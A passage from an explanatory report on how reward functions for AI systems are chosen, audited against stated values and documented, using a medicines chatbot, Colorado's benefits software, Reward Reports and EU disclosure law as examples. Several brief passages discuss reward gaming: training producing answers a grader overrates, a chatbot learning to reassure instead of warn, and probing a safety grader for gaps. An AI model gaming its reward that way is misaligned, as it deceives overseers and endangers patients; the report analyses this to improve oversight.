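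*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested a similar approach called EARS, in which language models choose what to measure and the program then learns weights from preferences between imagined outcomes. The tests covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two target rewards for each task that reflected different priorities. For insulin, one prioritised minimising health risks, and the other prioritised the cost of treatment and the risk of death.

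In the most practical version, a language model read a description of the priorities and stated the preferences. On the insulin task with health risks as the top priority, the reward EARS learned from those preferences had an agreement score of 0.85 with the target, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. On one traffic task, EARS scored about zero and direct writing scored 0.27. Each figure averages only three runs. EARS did better in most comparisons, which suggests that asking for preferences can recover a trade-off that a model misses when it writes the code itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't tried the method with human stakeholders, and they say it is unclear whether people can judge imagined outcomes that could never happen.

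### Retraining under many settings

A trade-off that looks important on paper may have little effect after training, or a large effect that nobody expected. The most direct way to measure the effect is a sensitivity analysis. The engineer lists the disputed choices, asks people with different priorities what range of values is defensible for each, trains systems across those ranges and compares their behaviour.

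Testing every combination of five choices with three settings each would take 243 training runs. Changing one choice at a time takes only 11, but can miss choices that matter only in combination. The engineer can first rescore saved answers under every setting, which needs no training. If a change hardly alters the order of the answers or the gaps between their scores, the engineer can probably leave it for later. The engineer can then train with the other changes, repeating each run to avoid mistaking chance for the effect of the change.

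The result of comparing reward functions depends heavily on which systems are included. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for learned simulators that developers use to train robots, compared success rates after training with different reward designs. For two of the designs, the success rates had a correlation of 0.92 across 18 results. Four of those results came from baselines that used neither reward, so their values were identical in both sets, which raised the correlation and made the choice of reward appear less important. The researchers therefore base their main comparison on the other 14 results. They also warn that a high correlation doesn't mean identical rankings, and that two rewards may share a bias.

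The engineer also has to choose what to measure, since average accuracy could hide a rise in dangerous answers about one rare drug. And the findings may hold for only one training set-up, as Booth and colleagues' experiments with the discount factor suggest.

### Where the tests stop working

A test can show that a reward is wrong only when people already agree on how to value the outcomes. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than crash it, and laws against drunk driving give a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. There is no similar standard for how many unnecessary referrals to a pharmacist are acceptable to prevent one dangerous answer. The health service can use the indifference point to see what trade-off its reward currently implies, but a nurse and a patient can still disagree about whether that point should be 25%.

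The tests also work poorly when a grader model or a reward model supplies the scores. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that gives an unsafe answer at most −10 and a refusal at most −5. Any other answer gets a helpfulness score from a reward model. If a helpful answer typically scores 5, attempting one has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever it is more than 33% likely to be safe. If a helpful answer typically scores 40, that threshold drops to 10%. Nobody can work out the trade-off from the −10 and −5 in the code without also knowing the scale of the reward model's scores.

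An engineer can still write example answers, run them through the real grader and compare the results. Knox and colleagues suggest that their checks can partly evaluate learned rewards this way. But the results apply only to the answers the engineer thought of, and training tends to produce answers that the grader overrates. In the chatbot's reward, for example, the calculation that six key facts offset one piece of dangerous advice assumes that the grader detects dangerous advice. If it misses a subtly wrong dose, that answer gets the full 1.2 points for safety.

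## Tracing each number to a stated value

Under the medicines chatbot's second reward function, attempting a hard question scores better on average than referring the patient whenever the chance of a safe answer is above 25%. A reader can calculate that threshold but can't tell whether the health service intended it unless someone has written down what each number is for. Software engineers keep such records by auditing code against a list of requirements. Designers use a method called value-sensitive design to work out what should be on the list.

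### Auditing code against requirements

A requirement is a statement of what software must do, such as "tell patients who report chest pain to call an ambulance". In a project that traces its requirements, each one has a source, such as a law or a client's decision, and an owner who can explain it and approve changes. Programmers label each piece of code with the requirement it serves. An auditor then looks for code that serves no requirement and for requirements that haven't been implemented.

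Colorado's benefits software shows what can happen without these checks. In September 2004 the state launched a system that decided who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that by April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and benefit calculations in that period. The count of rules comes from the system's release notes, which list corrections, so it leaves out errors nobody had noticed.

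| What the software did | What the law required | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|---|
| Denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of their income or assets | No such limits | Code with no requirement |
| Cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems | A drug conviction alone was no bar | Code that contradicts a requirement |
| Gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours | At least 20 hours a week | A requirement with no working code |

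The share of food stamp decisions with errors rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Incorrect rules probably don't explain the whole rise, since county staff were also struggling with the system. Officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds, and staff entered fictitious data to get the right result. In 2008 Colorado repaid the US Department of Agriculture $9.4 million for food stamp processing errors, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

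The contractor, EDS, had not tested whether the software's rules matched the policy, and the state piloted the software in a few counties for only 20 days. The rule about cancer patients stayed in place for about two years after a newspaper reported it. Citron recommends that independent policy experts write test cases with known correct outcomes, and that agencies run them before launch and after every policy change. Even a few cases can reveal errors. A 2007 audit of similar software in Texas ran six food stamp test cases, and the software got four wrong.

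One of Colorado's rules more closely resembles a reward function. The software included a question about whether food stamp applicants were beggars. Citron requested the programmers' notes under freedom-of-information law but received only the list of corrections, so she could not tell whether the question came from a programmer or an official. Citron distinguishes mistakes in encoding a policy, which an agency can simply fix, from interpretations that create a new rule, which the public should be able to comment on.

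Most value judgments in a reward function create new rules. An auditor could compare Colorado's code with the law, but no law covers whether a chatbot's answer may miss one key fact in five, as the 0.8 threshold allows. Someone therefore has to decide what the requirement is before an auditor can trace the threshold to it.

### A standard for recording values

IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard that the engineers' association IEEE approved in 2021, describes how an organisation can trace ethical values from its first ideas about a product through to the design. It covers AI systems. The international standards bodies adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022).

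Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how to turn values into requirements. A "value lead", who knows both ethics and engineering, brings together the project team and representatives of the people the system will affect. They discuss three questions about the system in widespread use: which benefits and harms it would bring, how it would affect people's character over time, and which of the team's own principles it would put at risk. The team groups the answers under a few core values, which the organisation's leaders and the representatives rank together. The team then turns each aspect of a core value into an "ethical value requirement", ideally with a testable threshold, and records it in a "value register".

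In one exercise, students in Vienna assessed a system for tracking older customers around a fashion shop. One group read a standard list of values first and named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group visited the shop instead and talked to customers, who mostly wanted to find a sales assistant quickly. Either the list or the visit could explain the difference, because each group did only one. Still, an engineer who has never met a patient could easily make a similar mistake about what patients want from the chatbot.

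The method also produces far more values than a reward function has terms. For a telemedicine company, students identified 54 possible harms to values and 63 possible benefits, so someone has to decide which ones the reward will measure.

Spiekermann and Winkler write that core values should only be ranked, not treated as trade-offs. A ranking is a poor guide to the weights in a weighted sum, because putting accuracy above readability is consistent with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and also with 0.55 and 0.45.

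There is little published evidence on how often software teams record values. *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Mougouei and Nurwidyantoro, 2019) found that only a small proportion of papers from leading conferences and journals between 2015 and 2018 directly considered human values, with few or no relevant papers for most of the values it looked for. A later survey, *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021), covers 51 studies on putting values into software, and 71 of the 78 institutions involved contributed to only one study. Both surveys examined research papers, so they provide little evidence of what working teams write down.

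### From a value to a design requirement

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed, combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. The people affected by the chatbot include some who never use it, such as a pharmacist who has to deal with its referrals. In the empirical investigation, designers interview and observe the people affected to learn what those people care about and how they use the technology. In the technical investigation, designers examine how features help or hinder each value, for example by checking whether a length penalty leads the chatbot to drop warnings. Designers move back and forth between the three, because they may learn from an interview that they misunderstood a value.

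In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) describes the values hierarchy, a tool for connecting values to features. The top level contains values such as privacy. The middle level contains norms, which state what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and the bottom level contains design requirements specific enough to build. Designers can work down from a value, or start with an existing requirement and ask what it is for. An auditor would take the second approach with a reward function that someone has already written.

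Each step down needs a judgment that the level above doesn't settle. Van de Poel shows this with a health app designed to protect privacy:

| What privacy means | What the app needs |
|---|---|
| Secrecy: others don't know about you | Collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a time |
| Control: you decide who knows what | Let users choose what to share with whom, and change their minds |
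| Context: information goes only where people find it fitting | Build in rules, so that a doctor can see data that an employer can't |

All three designers would say they value privacy, but each would build a different app. Even if they agreed on a definition, they would still have to settle the details. The designer who chose secrecy has to decide whether to delete data after a week or a year, and that definition doesn't specify which. Chicken housing, which Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions as another of van de Poel's examples, raises the same problem. People who agree that each hen should have enough room can still disagree about how many square centimetres that is.

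The gaps exist because the levels are linked by purpose. Deleting data after a week and deleting it after a year both serve secrecy, so choosing between them means considering something else, such as whether a doctor will need the data in six months.

### Taking the number from a scientific model

Engineers might avoid these judgments by taking the numbers from an established model. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical delivery drone should lose 10 points rather than 50 for a one-minute delay. They propose replacing such numbers with the mathematical models that specialists already use for similar decisions.

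For a drone dropping emergency aid, the researchers used published equations that predict how many people a disaster will kill, how many it will affect and how much the damage will cost, based on an area's size, population and economic output. They also tested drones that fly over a game reserve and drones that deliver defibrillators. In 90 experiments on simulated grids, the rewards based on models did better and gave more consistent results than the hand-set ones. The researchers wrote the hand-set rewards themselves, so the comparison may partly reflect how well they wrote them.

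A number from a model is easier to trace, because a reviewer can look up the equation and the data behind it. But engineers can still make a value judgment when they combine such numbers. Rigley and colleagues assumed that deaths, people affected and damage costs were equally important and multiplied them together. Doubling the damage costs therefore raises an area's estimated need for aid as much as doubling the number of deaths. Many people would disagree with that weighting, and the disaster equations don't support it. An auditor should ask for the source of the multiplication as well as the equations.

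### A length penalty traced from end to end

The chatbot's second reward function includes "− 0.1 × length", with length in hundreds of words. Suppose an auditor asks what this is for, and the engineer answers that long replies put people off. The value behind the penalty is then access, meaning that patients can use the answer. Access can conflict with accuracy, since a shorter answer may leave out a fact the patient needs.

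The health service first has to define access. It could mean that answers are quick to read, use plain words, or come in the patient's own language. Only the first definition gives a reason to penalise length. The service chooses that definition because many patients read the answers on a phone while holding the packet. If the main problem were difficult vocabulary, the service would do better to reward readability.

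Next, the team needs a norm, and it chooses "an answer should spend no more words on a fact than patients are willing to read". Another team might have chosen "every answer must fit on one screen", which would set a fixed length limit and could cut short an answer about five interacting medicines.

To turn the norm into a requirement, the team shows patients and pharmacists pairs of answers. Most accept 60 extra words for one more key fact but refuse 100, and the head pharmacist sets the limit at 80. Patients with poor eyesight might have preferred a limit of 40, so the number depends on whom the team asks.

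The engineer can now calculate the penalty. Accuracy has a weight of 2, so each of ten key facts is worth 0.2 points. For 80 words to lose 0.2 points, the penalty has to be 0.25 per 100 words. But when a question has only four key facts, each is worth 0.5 points, and the same penalty allows 200 words per fact. Dividing by the number of facts corrects this:

length penalty = 2.5 × length / number of key facts

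The table shows how the reward changes when an answer gains one key fact and either 60 or 100 words. To meet the requirement, the change must be positive in the 60-word columns and negative in the 100-word columns.

| Penalty per 100 words | Ten facts, +60 words | Ten facts, +100 words | Four facts, +60 words | Four facts, +100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, as first written | +0.14 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
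| 0.25 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.35 | +0.25 |
| 2.5 / number of facts | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.125 | −0.125 |

The new length penalty can outweigh safety, which is worth 1.2 points. On a question with four key facts, an answer loses 1.2 points for every 192 words, so a safe answer scores below an equally accurate but dangerous one that is 200 words shorter. The engineer could limit the length penalty to 1 point per answer, so that brevity alone never makes up for dangerous advice. But on four-fact questions, an answer reaches that limit at 160 words, and further padding doesn't lower its score. The reward would then also need a maximum length, with its own reason and owner.

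The finished record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 2.5 × length / number of key facts, up to 1 point |
| Values | Access (quick to read) and accuracy |
| Norm | Spend no more words on a fact than patients are willing to read |
| Requirement | One more key fact justifies up to 80 more words |
| Reason | Most patients and pharmacists accepted 60 words and refused 100 |
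| Owner | The head pharmacist, by name |
| Test before training | Adding a fact in 60 words raises the reward, and adding one in 100 words lowers it |
| Test after training | On high-risk questions, answers contain at least as many key facts as before |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or after any change to the other weights, the grader or the training algorithm |

The test after training is necessary because group relative scoring can cancel the size of the penalty, however carefully the team chose it.

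The review date matters because values and their meanings change. Van de Poel lists several ways this can happen, including changes in how important a value is relative to others and in what it requires in practice. If most patients started listening to the answers instead of reading them, 80 words per fact might be too many.

The record could also list the alternatives the team rejected. Van de Poel suggests that designers look for new designs that avoid a conflict between values. Here the chatbot could give a three-line summary and put the details behind a button. The penalty could then apply only to the summary, and the 80-word limit might no longer be needed.

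### What an audit of a reward file would flag

An auditor with a list of requirements could go through the chatbot's two reward functions and the training settings line by line. The findings might include these:

| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Code with no requirement | The five-word minimum for questions |
| A requirement with no code | The health service's policy is to refer urgent cases to a doctor, but no term rewards this |
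| Code that doesn't meet its requirement | A flat length penalty that allows 200 words per fact on short lists |
| A source but no reason | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 copied from an earlier paper |
| A number without an owner | The engineer who chose the 0.8 threshold has left |
| A change since the last approval | Someone lowered the accuracy weight from 0.7 to 0.4 after the pharmacist approved it |
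| A setting elsewhere that changes the effect | The training algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1 |

Code that no requirement calls for is not always a mistake. For example, a filter may remove empty messages that would crash the program, and the engineer can record that as the reason. The auditor can use Kraemer and colleagues' test for value judgments to decide which lines to examine more closely.

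This kind of audit can't find a requirement that nobody has thought of. If the health service never considered patients who can't reach a doctor, its list will omit them, and the code can still match the list perfectly. A team has to talk with patients to find the gap, so the empirical part of value-sensitive design is useful even to a team that already traces every line.

### Objections

Van de Poel reports two apparently opposite criticisms of value-sensitive design. One is that it has no ethical foundation for deciding whose values should take priority, and the other is that it assumes everyone shares the same values. He replies that designers work among people who disagree, so the method shouldn't rely on a single moral theory. People can also agree on a requirement for different reasons. A patient who wants quick answers and a manager who wants lower computing costs might both accept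 80 words per fact.

That reply is reasonable but leaves much unresolved. Van de Poel himself warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect everyone else. In the length example, the record shows that the head pharmacist had the final say, but that doesn't make the decision fair. A patient who disagrees can at least see from the record who made the decision and why, and can challenge that reasoning.

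Tracing may also turn into paperwork. An engineer who has tuned a weight to 0.3 can easily invent a reason for it afterwards, and a busy manager may approve fifty such entries in an afternoon. Colorado had plenty of documents, but the software still turned away cancer patients. The best protection is a test that the number can fail. Anyone can write that 0.1 "balances access and accuracy", but the original penalty still fails the 100-word test. Citron similarly wants contracts to require that software pass its tests before a state accepts it.

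The wording of the record also affects whether people outside the engineering team can question it. In *Using argumentation to design reward functions*, Chaput (2023) points out that a mathematical reward is hard to discuss with lawyers, philosophers and users. He proposes building rewards from a diagram of arguments for and against an action. He leaves open how this would fit into the design process, and he doubts that it could represent every moral value. A sentence like "one more fact justifies up to 80 more words" is a simpler way to open the discussion.

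We do not yet know whether tracing improves a trained system. Citron, Spiekermann and Winkler, and van de Poel report no trial of it on reward code. Van de Poel adds that few projects have followed a range of values from start to finish and then evaluated the result, and that there are no good methods for confirming that a design embodies the values its makers intended. The case for tracing rewards therefore rests mainly on analogy with other software. That analogy best supports the claim that tracing catches plain mismatches between code and policy, as in Colorado. It gives less support to the claim that recording the reason for a number leads to a better number. A useful trial would give two teams the same policy, have only one trace its numbers, and ask outsiders to compare the trained chatbots.

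Engineers may also object that they change the numbers too often to document them. Participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment each tried about four rewards in an hour, and filling in nine entries for every trial would be impractical. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* lists compatibility with agile development, in which teams work in short cycles and revise often, among the method's challenges.

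The team can instead trace the requirement and let the engineer tune freely within it. In the length example, any multiplier between 2 and about 3.3 passes the test before training, so the engineer can move from 2.5 to 3 without asking anyone. Going to 4 would need the pharmacist's approval, because patients would lose facts they had said were worth reading. The permitted range depends on the other weights. If the engineer halves the accuracy weight, the range becomes 1 to about 1.7, and the unchanged multiplier of 2.5 no longer meets the requirement. Running the tests automatically after every change would catch this within seconds.

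## Documenting reward choices

The record for the chatbot's length penalty covers only one number and is written for maintainers. Patients and regulators would need an account of the whole reward. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard format for such an account. The developer writes the report before release and revises it for as long as the system is in use.

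### What a Reward Report contains

The template has six parts. The table gives the main questions in each part, with answers the health service might write for its medicines chatbot.

| Part | Main questions | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom can people contact? | The health service, since March 2027; the head pharmacist |
| Optimization intent | What is the goal? Which measures are in the reward, and where did they come from? Which did the developer leave out, and why? What has gone wrong before? | Safe, complete and readable answers. Pharmacists listed the key facts. The service monitors complaints but doesn't reward the chatbot for avoiding them |
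| Institutional interface | Whose work does the system take over? Whom does it affect, and how can they object? | It replaces some calls to pharmacies, which also handle its referrals |
| Implementation | How did the developer scale the terms? What data did it filter out? Which technical tricks have a large effect? | One key fact is worth 80 words. A filter removes questions under five words. Training divides by the standard deviation |
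| Evaluation | How did the developer test the system, and against what standard? | Pharmacists' test questions, including short ones |
| System maintenance | When will the developer revisit the report? What would trigger an earlier review? What has changed, and why? | Every six months, or after any report of a dangerous dose |

For each measure in the reward, the developer has to state where it came from, such as a government agency, custom in the field or a GitHub repository. An engineer who copied weights of 0.9 and 0.1 from an earlier paper would have to say so.

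The documentation should also explain why measures were left out of the reward. Once a system is trained to improve a measure, that measure becomes a less reliable check on the system. If the chatbot earned points for avoiding complaints, it might learn to reassure patients it should have warned. The health service therefore has a good reason to monitor complaints without including them in the reward.

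The report ends with a changelog, which gives the date of each change and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues consider it the main difference between a Reward Report and other documents about AI systems.

### Why a model card is not enough

A model card is a short document about a trained model's intended uses and performance, and a datasheet describes how someone collected a dataset and what it contains. A developer could publish a new card with every version of a model. Suppose the health service publishes one when the chatbot's reward weights are 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for readability, and another after an engineer changes them to 0.4 and 0.6. Readers could see that accuracy had fallen, but not that anyone had changed the weights, what the engineer expected the change to do, or what result would have persuaded them to reverse it.

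Gilbert and colleagues argue that model cards leave out these assumptions. They add that a system's effects develop after release as people adapt to it, and that a developer can replace the model behind an unchanged interface. But a developer could add a section on rewards and a changelog to a model card, so the questions the developer answers matter more than the document's name.

### Four worked examples

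Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for four systems. One is MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. It orders films by this score:

score = 0.9 × rank by predicted rating + 0.1 × rank by recent popularity

Both ranks run from 0 to 1, and popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. The sample report gives the formula and the weights, and it cites evidence that the blend improves user satisfaction as the reason for using it. It doesn't include that evidence or any other weights the researchers tried. It also excludes film producers' interests because the site is too small to affect them. That seems fair for MovieLens, but a streaming service with the same formula could make it harder for obscure films to find an audience.

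The MovieLens changelog has a significant gap. Version 4.0, released in November 2014, added popularity to the score, as another part of the report explains. The changelog entry for that version lists a new interface, a choice of recommender models and a new source of film posters, but not the change to the score.

The second example is an invented deployment of Project Flow, a research system that uses automated cars to smooth traffic at a motorway exit in California. With speeds in metres per second, its reward is

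reward = 25 − |25 − overall speed| − 0.1 × total shortfall in following gaps

The shortfall is how many seconds each automated car's gap to the vehicle ahead falls below one second, summed across the cars. If ten cars each follow half a second too closely, the reward drops by 0.5, the same as if traffic slowed from 25 to 24.5 metres per second. A crash reduces the total reward more, because it ends the simulation and no further reward is added. The sample report records that stakeholders agreed on the numbers, but not why they chose 0.1.

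The fictional Project Flow changelog illustrates what the format could do. In April 2021, officials notice that the system is slowing diesel vehicles near the exit. They start to monitor diesel traffic but leave the reward alone, because accidents and drivers' complaints haven't increased. In June, residents of neighbouring Emeryville complain about noise and pollution from diesel vehicles on their streets. The officials go back to the earlier entries, identify the cause and set up a taskforce. A log of code changes alone would have missed the April decision to leave the reward as it was. Because the example is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often real officials would keep or consult such a log.

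The other two reports cover BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Meta's team helped with the BlenderBot 3 report, but it still has no reward formula or retraining schedule, and the entry on how the system measures its reward is blank. MuZero's reward is simple, since the system tries to win, yet its report has several blanks and an entry that reads "Not documented". The blanks are useful because they show which questions remain unanswered. They also show that outsiders can't complete a Reward Report without the developer.

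An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), recommended making the reports part of external oversight wherever safety is critical, so that third parties could audit design choices. There is little sign that this has happened. As of January 2026, the Reward Reports website was advertising for interns to help develop the project and listed no company or agency that used the format. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* teaches the idea, but Lambert, one of the format's inventors, worked there. Some developers may keep similar documents privately.

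### What developers publish now

Recent papers often give more detail about their rewards than the BlenderBot report could. The table compares two papers from large developers (*DeepSeek-R1* and Yuan and colleagues' account of GPT-5's safety training) with two research papers. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains agents that search for information and write long reports, and *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) trains models on maths and programming.

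| Source | Formula | Weights | Reasons | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Yes | Yes | The language reward makes reasoning readable | A smaller model trained without the language reward |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | None, because the formula multiplies two scores | Earlier refusals depended too much on wording | A comparison with the earlier approach |
| *Dr.Credit* | Yes | Yes | None beside the formula | None beside the formula |
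| *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* | Yes, as code | Yes | None beside the code | None beside the code |

The reasons listed in the table explain why a term exists, not why it has a particular weight. *Dr.Credit* gives a weight of 0.70 to report quality, 0.15 to citations, and 0.05 each to format, number of searches and length. If the other scores are equal, a report with perfect citations and a quality score of 70% earns slightly more than one with a citation score of zero and a quality score of 91%. Whether that is right depends on how much readers rely on the sources. The length term rewards longer reports, up to a cap, while many other developers penalise length.

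Printing the code lets outsiders find faults that a description would hide. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, a correct maths answer earns 2 points, perfect formatting earns 1, and an answer that contains "any integer" earns 0.5. The paper describes these scores as added "without additional weighting", but the points are themselves weights. The code for the last rule accepts only digits, so 5 earns the half point but −5 does not. A reader with only the description would assume that negative integers counted.

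Readers often learn more from the alternatives a designer rejected than from the reasons given for the final choice. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) gives results for three ways of training a model to describe medical scans. The results include a clinical score, which measures whether the findings are right, and a text score, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference report.

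| Reward | Clinical score | Text score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Accuracy and wording together | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| Accuracy first, wording added later | 0.516 | 0.097 |

The researchers rejected the mixed reward because it lowered clinical accuracy. The drop was only 0.004, and some hospitals might have accepted it in exchange for more familiar wording. The third method did better on both measures, so hospitals don't have to choose between them, but readers can only tell this from the published figures.

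*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares eight reward functions on the same 6,000 answers. A pass-or-fail reward scored 99.65% of them zero, so the researchers rejected it as useless for training. Six of the other rewards each gave full marks to at most 22 answers, while one of the two that the researchers designed gave full marks to 194. Anyone who wants full marks to mean that a cardiologist could find no fault has reason to check the additional 172 or more answers.

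Published alternatives can also help reviewers decide where to spend their time. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes reports of rare diseases, tested four sets of weights that all included a reward tied to the source article's identifier. The average scores differed by only 1.03 points. Removing that reward lowered the system's score for recognising what was new about a case by 3.3 points. A reviewer with limited time should probably ask about missing reward terms before exact weights.

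Many commercial models come with much less information. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. The average score was 97.0% for architecture and properties but 48.4% for training and data, and only seven models had full documentation of how the developer selected and cleaned the data. According to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), the preference data behind Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, and the policies that result from it, remain largely undocumented and closed to outside auditors.

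### A description of behaviour and the code that scores it

Companies have been more open about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which covers topics like conflicting instructions and dangerous requests. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness the foundation. The company also dropped much of the detailed style advice, because it expects more capable models to use judgment where their instructions don't settle a question.

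An engineer who has chosen to train for a value like honesty still has many numbers to choose. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%, but an engineer could sincerely claim to be training an honest chatbot with either penalty.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI tries to leave out training details because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. This is a good reason to omit internal data formats but a weaker one to omit reward weights, since changing a weight can change how a model behaves.

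OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training process covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers in other situations. OpenAI checks for such problems with a published set of test scenarios. These can show that a model refuses too often, but not which weight, filter or training example is responsible.

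Some promises are hard to check from a model's behaviour. The Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A chatbot that ends its answers with a friendly question might be helping the user or keeping them online. An auditor who could read the reward function would have much better evidence of which one the chatbot was trained to do.

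Transparency ratings may not close this gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers whether a developer discloses which behaviours it permits or prohibits and how it wants its models to respond. A developer could earn credit for both by publishing a document like the Model Spec, without revealing how training scores those behaviours.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires two kinds of technical documentation that bear on rewards. For AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, the documentation must cover "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much each parameter matters, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. The provider must also explain key design choices and describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime. These points overlap with much of a Reward Report. The duty to describe trade-offs is narrower, because it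 covers only the technical solutions that the provider adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It might not cover the choice between a complete answer and a short one.

Compliance Kit's *Technical documentation (Annex IV)* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027, and negotiations were still under way in May 2026. The duties apply from the original date unless that proposal became law before then.

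Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for, "as applicable" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for those already on the market.

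A voluntary code of practice gives providers a standard way to comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* recommends 400 words on the design of the training process and 200 on how and why the provider made its key choices. The form's example of a suitable answer mentions training on "a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" to make a model more useful and align it with human values. An answer at that level of detail would leave out the reward weights, although the whole formula in *Dr.Credit* fits on one line.

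Companies that sign the EU's GPAI Code of Practice also agree to describe how models that pose systemic risks are intended to behave. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that they should explain how a model handles serious conflicts, such as between honesty and withholding dangerous information. That would help the AI Office, but an order of priority still doesn't determine the weights in a reward function.

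The most specific European rule on weights is Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which covers recommender systems, not the training of chatbots. It requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The terms must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for the parameters' relative importance, and any options users have to change them. The rule has applied to platforms generally since 17 February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. A platform that ranked films as MovieLens does would have to explain why predicted ratings matter more than popularity, but it wouldn't have to publish the weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

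### Gaming, trade secrets and outdated reports

Publishing a reward can help people exploit it. A film studio that knew MovieLens's formula could arrange a burst of ratings just before a release. This risk is greatest for recommender systems, where outsiders compete for a high score. Patients have nothing to gain from exploiting a chatbot's length penalty, and training tends to uncover a reward's weaknesses whether or not anyone publishes it. Safety graders are riskier to disclose than length penalties, because someone who wants bomb-making instructions could study a grader's prompt to find cases the grader misses. A developer could publish the reward's weights and the reasons for them but withhold the prompts and test cases.

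Companies may also want to protect trade secrets. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* notes that training data is a key competitive advantage and that exposing it can have legal consequences. Reward weights seem less valuable to a competitor, since weights tuned for one training setup may not work in another. For the same reason, a published weight means little unless the developer also discloses the settings that affect it.

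Disclosure to auditors alone would answer much of both objections, and European law already works partly this way. The AI Office and national authorities can request the training section of the *Model Documentation Form*, but only what is strictly necessary for their task and under rules that protect trade secrets. Companies that build on the model don't receive this section. An auditor could then verify a company's promise not to train for time on site, and the company wouldn't have to publish its code.

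But auditors may not know what to look for. In the Project Flow story, the officials had the changelog, but it was the residents who heard the noise outside their windows. A health service could give auditors the full reward function and publish the main trade-offs in words, such as "one more key fact justifies up to 80 more words". Patients could then object to that judgment without seeing the code.

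The objection that reports go out of date is harder to dismiss because the sample reports already contain errors. Besides the omission in the MovieLens changelog, the Project Flow report lists two different versions as the first to record the problem with diesel vehicles. European rules require providers to keep documentation current. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must update the form after relevant changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after a model's release. But comparing two versions of a 400-word summary may not reveal that a weight changed from 0.7 to 0.4.

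Software could prevent the simplest omissions. The developer could store every weight, threshold and filter in one file and have the release program reject any version in which a number had changed without a new changelog entry. Engineers could still experiment, since the check would apply only at release. A program can't judge whether the reason in the entry is good, so a person would still have to read it.

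## Who can challenge a reward choice and change it

Suppose a patient with poor eyesight learns that the medicines chatbot may spend up to 80 more words on each key fact, and thinks that is too many. Knowing the number helps only if the health service has to respond. People affected by a reward choice need to be able to object, get an answer with reasons, and have the number changed if their objection is sound. Europe's disclosure duties mainly help people find something to object to. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list an internal Facebook memo about a similar gap. It covers why telling users about demotions, which push posts down the feed, doesn't necessarily convince them that the demotions are justified.

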